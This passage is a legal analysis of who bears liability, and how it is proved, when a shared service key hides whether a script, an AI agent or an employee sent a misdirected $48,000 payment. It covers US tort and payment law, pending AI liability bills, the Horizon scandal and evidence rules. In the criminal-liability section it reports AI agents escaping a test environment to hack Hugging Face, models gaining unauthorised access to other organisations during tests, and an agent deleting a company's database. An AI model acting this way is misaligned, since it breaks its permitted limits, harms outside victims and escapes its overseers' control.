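
The company doesn't know which of the four possible users made the 02:14 payment. For most purposes outside the company, this doesn't help it, because it is responsible whichever user made the payment, though the legal reason differs slightly in each case.

| Who or what sent the payment | Why it is probably the company's act |
|---|---|
| The script | It is the company's tool |
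| The agent, on its own schedule | It is the company's tool, even if the result was unexpected |
| The agent, for Ana | It is the company's tool, and Ana was using it in her job |
| Ben, by hand | He is an employee, and the company gave him a key that the payment service had agreed to accept |

A bank doesn't have to prove which row is correct if the same customer is responsible in all of them. Ben's row is the weakest, since he may have had no authority to make payments. Even in that case, the company would have to explain why it gave him a working key.

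A fifth possibility, that a thief used a copied key, would help the company most, because under the ordinary rules a thief's payment isn't the company's act. But bank transfers between US businesses are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, not the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under Article 4A, a payment order can bind the company even if nobody there authorised it, provided the bank and the company agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith.

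The company can then shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with its payments or security procedure, or from anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained the key from a source it controlled. If the shared key leaves the company unable to tell whether a script or an engineer sent the order, it can't prove any of this, and that failure counts against it. The company might do better to challenge the security procedure itself, because the bank could struggle to show that accepting a single long-lived key for a $48,000 transfer was commercially reasonable.

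Even if the company is bound by the payment, it can ask supplier 3318 to return the money, because people who receive money by mistake generally have to give it back. The supplier may be able to keep the money if the company really owed that amount, or if the supplier has already spent it in good faith. The company would also have to say what the mistake was. If Ana asked for a payment to supplier 3381, she believed the money was going there, which is an ordinary human mistake. If the agent ran on its schedule, no person believed anything about this payment, and a court would have to look for an earlier mistaken belief, perhaps one held by whoever set up the schedule. If Ben sent the payment without authority, the claim would rest on his lack of authority instead. The company can plead these alternatives together, since in each case supplier 3318 has money it was never meant to have.

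## Liability for harm done by agents

The company can ask supplier 3318 to return the $48,000 without showing that anyone was careless. People seeking compensation for harm usually have to prove more than a mistake, and some have no contract with the company. Suppose supplier 3381, which should have received the money, is a heating firm that had refused to repair the company's office boiler until the company paid its bill. The office stays cold, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins $30,000 of stock in the bookshop next door. The bookshop's owner wants compensation and doesn't much care whether the script, the agent or Ben sent the payment at 02:14.

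Four routes to liability matter most here. The details vary between US states.

| Route | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Likely defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and this caused foreseeable harm | The deployer, and sometimes the developer |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a civil wrong while doing their job | The employer |
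| Product liability | A commercial seller supplied a defective product, and the defect injured someone or damaged other property | The developer or vendor |
| Offences that require intent | The defendant did something the law forbids, with the required state of mind | A person, or a company through its employees |

### Negligence

The bookshop could accuse the company of several careless acts, and which one it chooses affects whether it needs to know who sent the payment. Sharing the key was careless, but it may not have caused the flood. With separate keys, the payment might still have gone to the wrong supplier and left a clearer log. Failing to set the agent a spending limit caused the flood only if the agent sent the payment. The bookshop would do better to complain that the company never compared large payments with approved bills, because that check would probably have stopped the payment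 whichever of the four possibilities is true.

Judges sometimes decide whether a missing precaution was careless with a formula from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). Skipping the precaution is negligent if its cost is less than the expected harm it would prevent. Say the check costs $2,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $30,000 loss to a neighbour from 10% to 2%. The expected saving is:

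`(0.10 − 0.02) × $30,000 = $2,400`

Since $2,400 is more than $2,000, the company should have had the check. The bookshop must also show that the harm was foreseeable, which is plausible because the heating firm had refused to work. If the firm had given no warning, a flood would be a remote result of a misdirected payment, and this claim would probably fail no matter who had acted. The bookshop might then argue that the company knew its office had no heating in winter and did nothing, a claim that has little to do with the payment.

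The claim also depends on the kind of loss. If the flood had only closed the street and cost the bookshop a day's sales, many US courts would reject the claim, because they generally don't allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. Many mistakes by agents cause only financial loss. For example, the car rental firms that lost a Saturday's business when an agent deleted PocketOS's database would have to rely mostly on their contracts.

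Identifying who was responsible matters more to Ben than to the bookshop. Employees are personally liable for damage they carelessly cause at work, although claimants usually pursue the employer because it has more money. The company also needs evidence against Ben in particular before it can fairly discipline him, and a log showing only "svc-payments" doesn't identify him.

### Vicarious liability

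If Ben carelessly typed the wrong supplier number while doing his job, the company is liable even if it trained and supervised him well. If the agent made the same mistake, the bookshop would have to find a person who was careless, because the Restatement treats a program as an instrument, not an employee. This is an important exception to the idea that the company owes outsiders the same whether an employee or an agent acted. A company that gives Ben's work to an agent might reduce its liability for the same mistakes.

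In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) warns that if companies could blame faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software that is cheaper and also frees them from liability. He argues that the law should treat AI agents as legal agents of whoever deploys them. He cites the Air Canada decision and a German ruling from June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The German court rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers themselves.

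Both decisions concern what a company's software told people, so they don't establish that the same rule covers a misdirected payment. Schneier's rule also needs a standard for judging the software's actions, since an employer is liable only for an employee's wrongful acts, not for every accident. A court could ask whether a careful clerk with the same instructions would have paid 3318 instead of 3381. This test seems workable and would make the company's liability for the agent roughly match its liability for Ben.

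The vicarious claim might still fail if Ben sent the money to a friend's business for his own benefit, because the company could argue that he wasn't doing his job. The bookshop would then have to rely on its negligence claim about the missing check.

### Product liability

The bookshop's product claim would be against whoever sold the invoice agent, not the company. The bookshop might argue that the design was defective because the agent didn't stop when the supplier number in Ana's request differed from the one in the payment. Many US courts require a claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, and a simple check that the two numbers match would be a good candidate.

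This claim depends heavily on who or what acted. If Ben sent the payment by hand, the agent's design had nothing to do with the flood. If the agent sent it, the bookshop may still need to know whether the fault was in the model, the harness or the prompt that Ben rewrote, because different people supplied them.

US courts also disagree about whether software is a product, whereas the EU's new Product Liability Directive defines it as one. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed against Character Technologies, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

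The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, a deployer could be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Ben's new prompt might count as a substantial modification, though editing a prompt looks more like ordinary use.

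Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes another provision that would help people who can't examine the software. A court could infer a defect without proof of a specific one if the incident was of a kind that "ordinarily occurs as a result of a defect" and wasn't "solely the result of other causes". The bookshop would have trouble meeting the second condition, because Ben's sending the payment by hand would be another cause.

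To recover its loss from the vendor, the company would normally have to sue under its contract, because the loss is purely financial. That contract may limit the vendor's liability to something like a year's fees. The company would also have to prove that the agent made the payment, and the vendor would point out that Ben had the key. The company's insurer may raise the same difficulty, since a policy that covers theft by employees won't necessarily cover a mistake by software. The company can therefore owe the bookshop $30,000 no matter who made the payment, and recover none of it because it doesn't know whether it was Ben or the agent.

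### Offences that require intent

For most serious crimes, the prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew or meant to do. If Ben sent $48,000 to a friend's business on purpose, he probably committed theft or fraud. If Ana told the agent to make that payment for the same reason, she is just as guilty, because using software to commit a crime is no defence. If she mistyped the number, or the agent misread it, there was probably no crime, but the log could contain the same line in all of these cases.

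The company's criminal liability also depends on the person. US federal courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Ben's theft from the company wouldn't meet that test. The agent isn't an employee and has no intent that a court recognises, so a prosecutor can't attribute a crime to the company based on the agent's acts alone.

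A much larger incident has made this a practical problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

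*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that nobody at either company told the agents to attack outsiders. Law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But under Justice Department policy, prosecutors who bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must be ready to show that the accused knew at the time why the access wasn't allowed. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to that law for a charge as it stands.

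Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the defence gets weaker with each incident, because only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this, and after several hacks another one is at least "knowing". This is a good argument that AI companies should take more care, but a weaker one about intent, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing, at the time, that one is breaking into Hugging Face. Lawyers usually call the first recklessness, and the parts of the hacking law that cover access without permission require more than that.

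Some penalties don't require intent. If supplier 3318 were on a US sanctions list, the Treasury could impose a civil penalty on the company for the payment even if nobody there knew about the listing. Who sent the payment would then hardly matter, except perhaps to the size of the penalty.

### Ferguson, Bessent and Weil

After the Hugging Face attack, US officials and scholars began to argue about whether existing law was enough. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, thinks it's too early for new laws. At a Reuters event on September 25, he objected to language that makes agents sound like independent actors. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

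Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, contrasts this with Ferguson's position in 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool for what customers might do with it would discourage innovation. The two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers would have written the fake reviews, whereas OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

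Ferguson's comparison fits the invoice agent well if Ana asked for a payment to 3318 and got one. It fits less well if she asked for 3381, and hardly at all if an agent hacks a company nobody mentioned, because in those cases the tool did something its user hadn't told it to do. The FTC can still act in such cases, because the law it enforces bans unfair practices that cause substantial harm consumers can't reasonably avoid, and it doesn't require intent. The agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that reportedly covers their controls on agents. Even a successful case wouldn't normally compensate the bookshop.

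Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now face an unofficial federal standard and will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task, with what permissions and limits. This goes further than Ferguson's remark, which isn't a rule. But a company under investigation would be much better off with such logs than with entries that show only "svc-payments".

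Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Existing law often doesn't make the creator liable. The bookshop would have to prove a defect or carelessness by the developer, and someone who lost only money might have no claim in tort. Some of the bills now before Congress come closer than current law to what Bessent described.

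Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Weil is right about many offences that require intent. The gap in liability is smaller in civil law, where a deployer that skipped an obvious precaution can be liable for negligence whatever the agent was trying to do. The gap is widest when an agent causes harm even though everyone took reasonable care. Hugging Face could try to sue OpenAI for failing to contain its agents, but if its losses were mainly the cost of investigating the attack, the rule against claims for purely financial loss might be an obstacle.

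The White House has also asked for incident reports, which liability law doesn't provide. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, the government's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It said it wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification" or a "failure to take responsibility". These reports would help victims who have no way to trace an agent. But they depend on the company noticing the incident, which took Anthropic 72 days in the Philadelphia case.

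### AB 316 and the federal proposals

California passed AB 316 before any of these incidents. Under the law, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law doesn't create a new claim, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability or how much of the fault was theirs.

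If the case were in California, AB 316 would prevent the company from defending itself against the bookshop by saying that the agent had chosen supplier 3318 on its own. The company could still argue that Ben sent the payment, because that is an argument about causation. The bookshop would still have to prove its claim, including carelessness.

Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking law instead. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that their AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. The operator is whoever runs the agent, usually the deployer. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss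 by hacking, and that a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

The developer's standard is close to ordinary negligence, which is unusually low for a serious crime. Murphy has said executives could go to prison. The operator's standard is harder to interpret, because recklessness is normally a person's state of mind and software doesn't have one. Courts would presumably consider whether the operator was reckless in running the agent.

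Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bill would not help the bookshop, because no hacking took place.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is closer to the bookshop's problem. Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a draft on October 7. Nicholas Wu (2026) reports in Semafor's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill aims to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*, would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

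| Measure | Status | Who is liable | For what | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | California law since January 2026 | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI, if another law makes them liable | Any harm that already supports a claim | Unchanged, but the AI's autonomy is no defence |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senate bill, October 2026 | Operators and developers | Hacking by agents | Operators: knowledge that the agent would recklessly cause harm. Developers: no reasonable safeguards, and actual or expected knowledge of the agent's hacking ability |
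| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Developers | Harm to third parties | Liability even with reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers | A model's unintended actions against third parties | Covers harm that nobody intended |

AB 316 doesn't require anyone to identify agents or keep logs, and the published outlines of the three federal proposals include no such duty. The omission is strange because the federal proposals apply only if an AI system caused the harm, which a shared account can make hard to prove.

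A separate bill, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, does address identification. Introduced in July, it would have the FTC run a registry of companies that provide agents. According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, people could use the list to establish human ownership of agents on social media and other platforms. The registry might help the bookshop find the vendor's address, but it wouldn't show whether the vendor's agent made the payment.

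### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The CLAIM Act would apply this rule to developers, and Weil has argued since 2024 for applying it to some dangerous uses of AI. Strict liability could seem a natural way to handle harm done through a shared account, since nobody would have to work out whether Ana, Ben or the manager was careless.

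The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. Take the earlier numbers, but assume now that the whole risk comes from the agent. After the company adds its $2,000 check, a 2% chance of a $30,000 loss remains each year, for an expected cost of $600. Under negligence, the neighbours bear that cost because the company has done everything the law requires. If the agent saves the company $500 a year after the cost of the check, the company would keep it running, although it costs other people more than it saves. Under strict liability, the company would bear the $600 itself and would have good reason to turn the agent off.

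Strict liability would also give the company a reason to improve its records. A company that has to pay the bookshop in any case will want to recover the money from the vendor, which requires proving that the agent sent the payment. This puts the cost of attribution on the company, which is best able to reduce it because it can build separate credentials and logs and the bookshop can't.

Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove who or what caused the harm. If the rule covers agents but not employees or ordinary scripts, the bookshop must show that an agent sent the payment, which the log doesn't record. A rule meant to avoid the attribution problem could therefore encourage companies to keep shared accounts, because the company in this case could always suggest that Ben sent the payment.

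Making only the developer strictly liable also gives the company deploying the agent less reason to be careful. The developer didn't share the key, write Ben's prompt or decide against checking large payments, and it may have no way to see any of this. The law could encourage the company to be more careful by letting the developer recover part of the money from it if it was careless, but the two would then have to argue about who did what.

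A rule that holds developers liable even when they took care could also discourage useful software. Ferguson worried about discouraging innovation in the Rytr case, and that worry applies more strongly to such a rule, especially for small developers who can't easily insure themselves. A developer might still cause so much damage that it went bankrupt and left most victims unpaid. To address this, Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the same conduct risked a disaster too large to insure.

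Courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the usual test, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and remains highly risky even with reasonable care. Letting a swarm of agents practise hacking might qualify, but paying invoices almost certainly doesn't, so strict liability in the bookshop case would require a new statute.

That statute could attach liability to the account instead of the AI. The company would answer for any harm done through svc-payments by anyone or anything it had allowed to use the account, and the bookshop wouldn't need to know which of them acted. New York's car law is a partial precedent. It makes the owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with the owner's permission, but the owner can avoid liability by showing that the driver had no permission. A company could similarly blame a thief with a copied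 key, so the statute would have to specify who bears the loss when the records can't show whether a thief used the account.

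## Proof in court when the record does not show who acted

A court has to decide a case even when nobody can establish what happened, and the result then depends on who has the burden of proof. Usually the party making a claim must prove every part of it. In a civil case, that party must show that each part is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden loses.

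A shared account can therefore hurt either side. If the company sues the vendor of the invoice agent over the $48,000, it must prove that the agent sent the payment, and the vendor can point out that the log shows only "svc-payments". If the company wants its bank to bear the loss under Article 4A, it must prove that nobody it trusted with its payments sent the order, and that claim fails because the same log entry doesn't identify the sender.

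Judges can ease the burden of proof with a presumption, a conclusion they accept until the other side produces evidence against it. This helps the party with less access to the records only if the presumption favours that party. In the British Post Office cases, it favoured the Post Office, which had more access to the records.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system operated by Fujitsu, in 2000. The subpostmasters who ran its branches had to compare their cash and stock with Horizon's figures every four or five weeks and make up any shortfall. Horizon gave them no way to record that they disputed a figure. The Post Office prosecuted many of them, and the BBC puts the number wrongly accused at more than 900. A 2024 Act of Parliament quashed convictions based on Horizon (Mayer Brown, *Technology in disputes*, 2025). The Post Office Horizon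 IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs had produced illusory losses in branch accounts, and that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this.

Unlike the svc-payments log, Horizon's records seemed to name the person behind every transaction. Each user logged on with a unique ID and password, according to a witness statement published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. But Fujitsu's support staff could also insert transactions from outside the branch. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) explains that, in the version of Horizon used until 2010, the software that delivered an insertion gave it the ID of whoever was logged on at that counter. If nobody was logged on, it left the ID blank.

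Fujitsu staff sometimes labelled an insertion with a counter number the branch didn't have, such as 11 instead of 1, so that the subpostmaster could spot it, but nothing forced them to. If they used a real counter number, the transaction looked in the records as if somebody in the branch had made it. Fujitsu disclosed this only in January and February 2019, nearly three years after the subpostmasters had started their claim, and one of its own senior witnesses hadn't known about it.

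Fujitsu's staff access records couldn't fill the gap. It kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when those users logged on and off. One role let staff do almost anything to branch data. They used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, but there was very little detail about why. Fraser found the controls inadequate.

Richard Roll, who had worked on Fujitsu's support team, testified that when the team couldn't find the cause of a shortfall, "it was assumed that the postmaster was to blame", and Fraser accepted this. In a 2010 case, a system fault doubled a £4,000 transfer and left the branch with an apparent loss. Fujitsu's engineers never fully explained the fault. At one point somebody recorded the cause as "User", although Fraser saw nothing to suggest the user had caused it.

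Fraser found a material risk that Horizon caused shortfalls, which was enough to defeat the Post Office's case that this was extremely unlikely. He didn't find that a remote insertion had caused any particular subpostmaster's shortfall. The Horizon situation most resembles that of an AI agent working under a person's own login, since that record also names somebody who may not have acted.

### The presumption that computers work

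Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English court had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, decided that this requirement "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. It preferred a presumption, quoted in IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", and it counted computers as mechanical instruments.

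According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a court in England and Wales presumes that the computer was operating correctly unless the defendant shows that it may not have been. Whoever relies on the record must then prove that it was. A subpostmaster had little chance of showing that the computer may have been at fault. Fraser found that branches' own reports were too limited to reveal what had caused many shortfalls. The only record of which keys someone had pressed was in audit data held by Fujitsu, and even the Post Office had to request it under a contract that set a price for such requests.

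Reform has been slow. The ministry's consultation, which closed in April 2025, proposed changing the presumption only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and not for what a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academics who study AI in criminal justice, wanted to put the burden on the prosecution, with three tiers of scrutiny. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords debated an amendment that would abolish the presumption in criminal cases and require prosecutors to offer "a reasonable demonstration" of reliability, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported that a minister, Lord Stockwood, then said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion".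 In September the ministry's consultation page still showed no response.

The proposed boundary would be awkward to apply to agents. A prompt log contains both Ana's message, which the system only captured, and the agent's account of what it did, which software generated. A court might have to apply different rules to two lines of the same file.

Reform would also do little about shared accounts, because the computer may be working properly. The payment service correctly recorded that somebody used the svc-payments key. Horizon's insertion software also worked as designed when it attached the ID of whoever was logged on. A court that presumes a computer was working properly should still require separate evidence of who was using it.

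### Authenticating the log

US federal courts instead require a party offering a record to authenticate it, which means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims it is. For a machine record, a witness can describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify this in writing rather than testify. An engineer at the payment service could probably write the certification in one page.

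That would authenticate the line as a record of a call made with the company's key. The company would need more evidence to offer it as a record of something Ben did. In *United States v Vayner* (2014), a federal appeals court overturned a conviction because prosecutors had used a social media page with the defendant's name and photograph on it without showing that he had created it. The link to Ben is weaker here, because the line shows "svc-payments" rather than his name.

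The agent's trace would probably be admissible if the company still had it. The federal rule against hearsay covers statements by people, so it doesn't obviously exclude text from a model. But nobody can cross-examine the agent, and a jury might give its explanations too much weight, as Crane did with the PocketOS agent's "confession".

### Several suspects and one payment

Courts have sometimes helped claimants who couldn't tell which of several people had harmed them. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail, and a pellet hit their companion Charles Summers in the eye, but he couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could show that he hadn't caused the injury. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

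Alternative liability doesn't fit svc-payments well. Both hunters had carelessly fired towards Summers, so the court knew that each had done wrong. At 02:14 only one user sent the payment, and the others, who merely had the key, may have done nothing wrong. Unlike Summers, the company also helped create its own difficulty of proof, by sharing the key. Alternative liability would fit better if two vendors' agents had both carelessly sent instructions to pay the wrong supplier, the payment service had acted on only one instruction, and an outsider had suffered the harm.

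A jury may also infer that a defendant was careless if the defendant controlled whatever caused an accident and the accident wouldn't normally happen without carelessness. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who didn't have to prove what the warehouse staff had done wrong.

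This suits the bookshop whose stock the burst pipe ruined. The company controlled svc-payments, and all the account's known users belonged to the company, so the bookshop can treat the account much like the warehouse. It would still have to persuade the jury that large payments rarely go astray unless someone was careless. Jurors may be receptive to that argument. Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

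The inference is much less useful to the company, since neither Ben nor the vendor had sole control of the account. The nearest precedent for applying it to a group is *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The California Supreme Court required all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain their conduct. But he had been unconscious and in their care, whereas the company set the rules for its own account. Courts have mostly limited *Ybarra* to medical cases.

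Control of an account is also weak proof that a particular person used it. In *Cobbler Nevada v Gonzales* (2018), a film company sued Thomas Gonzales because somebody had shared its film illegally through his internet connection. Gonzales ran an adult care home where residents and visitors could also use the connection. The Ninth Circuit held that being the subscriber wasn't enough to suggest that he had shared the film. Ben has a stronger argument than Gonzales did, because svc-payments isn't registered to him.

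### Logs deleted and logs never made

The company deleted the agent's traces for that night. In a US federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the consequences if a party should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it.

The duty to preserve evidence normally begins when a party should reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the company's system erased traces every 30 days and nobody noticed the missing money for six weeks, the company probably did not breach the duty. But if the finance director was already writing to lawyers on day ten, the company should have stopped the deletion.

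The consequences then depend on harm and intent. If the loss prejudiced the other side, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the prejudice, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The judge must find that the company intended to deprive the other side of the traces, not just that it was grossly careless, before telling the jury to presume that they were unfavourable or ending the case.

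Rule 37(e) covers only lost information, so it doesn't apply if the company never recorded any traces. Companies have no general duty to create evidence for future lawsuits. This gives them a bad incentive, since a company that logs nothing avoids a sanction it might face if it kept logs under a careless deletion policy.

Missing logs can still count against a company in other ways. The company may be unable to meet its own burden of proof. It may also have broken a specific duty to keep records, and courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof as a result. In *Anderson v Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), an employer hadn't kept the records of working hours that the law required. The US Supreme Court let workers prove their hours by reasonable inference and left the employer to disprove the estimate. This approach would be a good model for cases about AI agents, but it would need a law that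 requires companies to keep the records.

Fraser took a similar view of missing records in the Horizon case. A Fujitsu procedure called for monthly figures on problems with the system, but when the subpostmasters asked for them, Fujitsu replied that they didn't exist. Fraser called this a "stark deficiency" in Horizon's robustness. He had to decide how good the system was, so poor record-keeping was directly relevant. In a dispute about who sent one payment, a missing record shows that the company kept poor records, but it doesn't identify the sender.

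### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further in helping claimants who can't find out how a product works internally. It covers products, including software, that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable rules on evidence. An invoice agent that entered service in November 2026 would normally fall under the old rules.

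Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter if the evidence were thousands of lines of agent traces.

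Article 10 leaves the claimant with the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the link between them, but adds several presumptions:

- The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
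- It presumes either or both if the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these.

Even if everyone in the invented case were in the EU, the company couldn't use the directive to recover its $48,000. Only natural persons can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they don't use for work. The bookshop's stock isn't covered either, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. But if the burst pipe had also ruined the furniture of a tenant who lived next door, the tenant could sue the vendor.

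The shared account would then be a problem for the tenant. Article 9 covers the defendant's evidence, and the vendor may have no records of who used the company's key. Those records belong to the company, which isn't the defendant. That would be different if the company had developed the agent for its own use, because the directive would then treat it as the manufacturer.

It is also unclear whether Article 10 would let a court presume that the agent, not Ben, sent the payment. The presumption for excessive difficulties covers the causal link and isn't limited to technical complexity, so the tenant could try to rely on it. The vendor would reply that the difficulty came from the company's sloppy account management, not from the vendor's product. The tenant would face a similar problem if no log was ever made, because a defendant can't disclose evidence that doesn't exist, and the missing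 log probably wouldn't trigger the first presumption.

### The company against the agent's vendor

To recover the $48,000 under its contract, the company has to prove that the agent sent the payment and that this broke a promise the vendor had made. It has the earlier estimate, based on call volumes and the memo, of a 77% chance that the agent was acting for Ana, a 23% chance that it was running on schedule, and a less than 1% chance that Ben sent the payment. The agent sent the payment in both of the likelier cases, so the company seems to need no further proof of that. The 77% chance that the agent was acting for Ana is also well above the 50% that a civil claim requires.

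Courts are often unwilling to decide cases on odds like these. In *Smith v Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced Betty Smith's car off course at night in Massachusetts. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company had a licence to run a bus line on that street. The state's highest court held that mathematical odds in her favour weren't enough.

The 77% is open to the same objection. If the company relied on it in 100 such disputes, it would win all 100, including about 23 in which Ana had asked for nothing. The philosophers David Enoch and Levi Spectre and the legal scholar Talia Fisher argued in 2012 that the law has reason to prefer evidence that would have been different if the facts had been different. A prompt log would meet that standard, but the 77% does not, because it would be the same whatever Ana did that night. A judge may also see little reason to reward a company with a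 favourable estimate after it deleted the traces that could have settled the matter.

The evidence that the agent sent the payment is better because it depends on the memo, a feature of this particular payment that the script has never produced. The vendor could still argue that wrong payments aren't like normal ones, or that a thief had the key. But a judge could reasonably let a jury decide whether the agent sent it, especially if an engineer explained how the script worked.

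The company should therefore choose a claim that doesn't depend on whether Ana was involved. If the company owed supplier 3318 nothing and the vendor had promised that the agent would pay only against approved bills, the payment broke that promise whether or not she was involved. If the company instead claims that the agent misread Ana's message, it has to prove that there was a message and what it contained.

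It should also ask for the vendor's records. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may have logged the model's output at 02:14. A matching payment instruction in that log would be far more persuasive than any calculation. If the vendor deleted the log after receiving the company's complaint, Rule 37(e) would help the company.

### The company against Ben

The same figures almost rule out a claim against Ben. The company might respond with a well-known mistake, arguing that Ben must have paid the wrong supplier because the agent hardly ever does. Sally Clark, an English solicitor, was found guilty in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons after an expert put the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million. The calculation wrongly treated the deaths as independent, and jurors could easily confuse the rarity of an innocent explanation with the chance that she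 was innocent. Double murders of babies are also very rare. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003, mainly because of undisclosed medical evidence. Experts think a similar miscarriage of justice "could still occur" (Hilborne, 2026, *Similar miscarriage of justice to Sally Clark case “could still occur”*).

Suppose the agent pays the wrong supplier once in 10,000 calls and Ben does so once in 1,000. In the hour around 02:14, the agent normally makes 195 calls with a memo and Ben makes one. The expected numbers of wrong payments are:

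`Agent: 195 × 0.0001 = 0.0195`

`Ben: 1 × 0.001 = 0.001`

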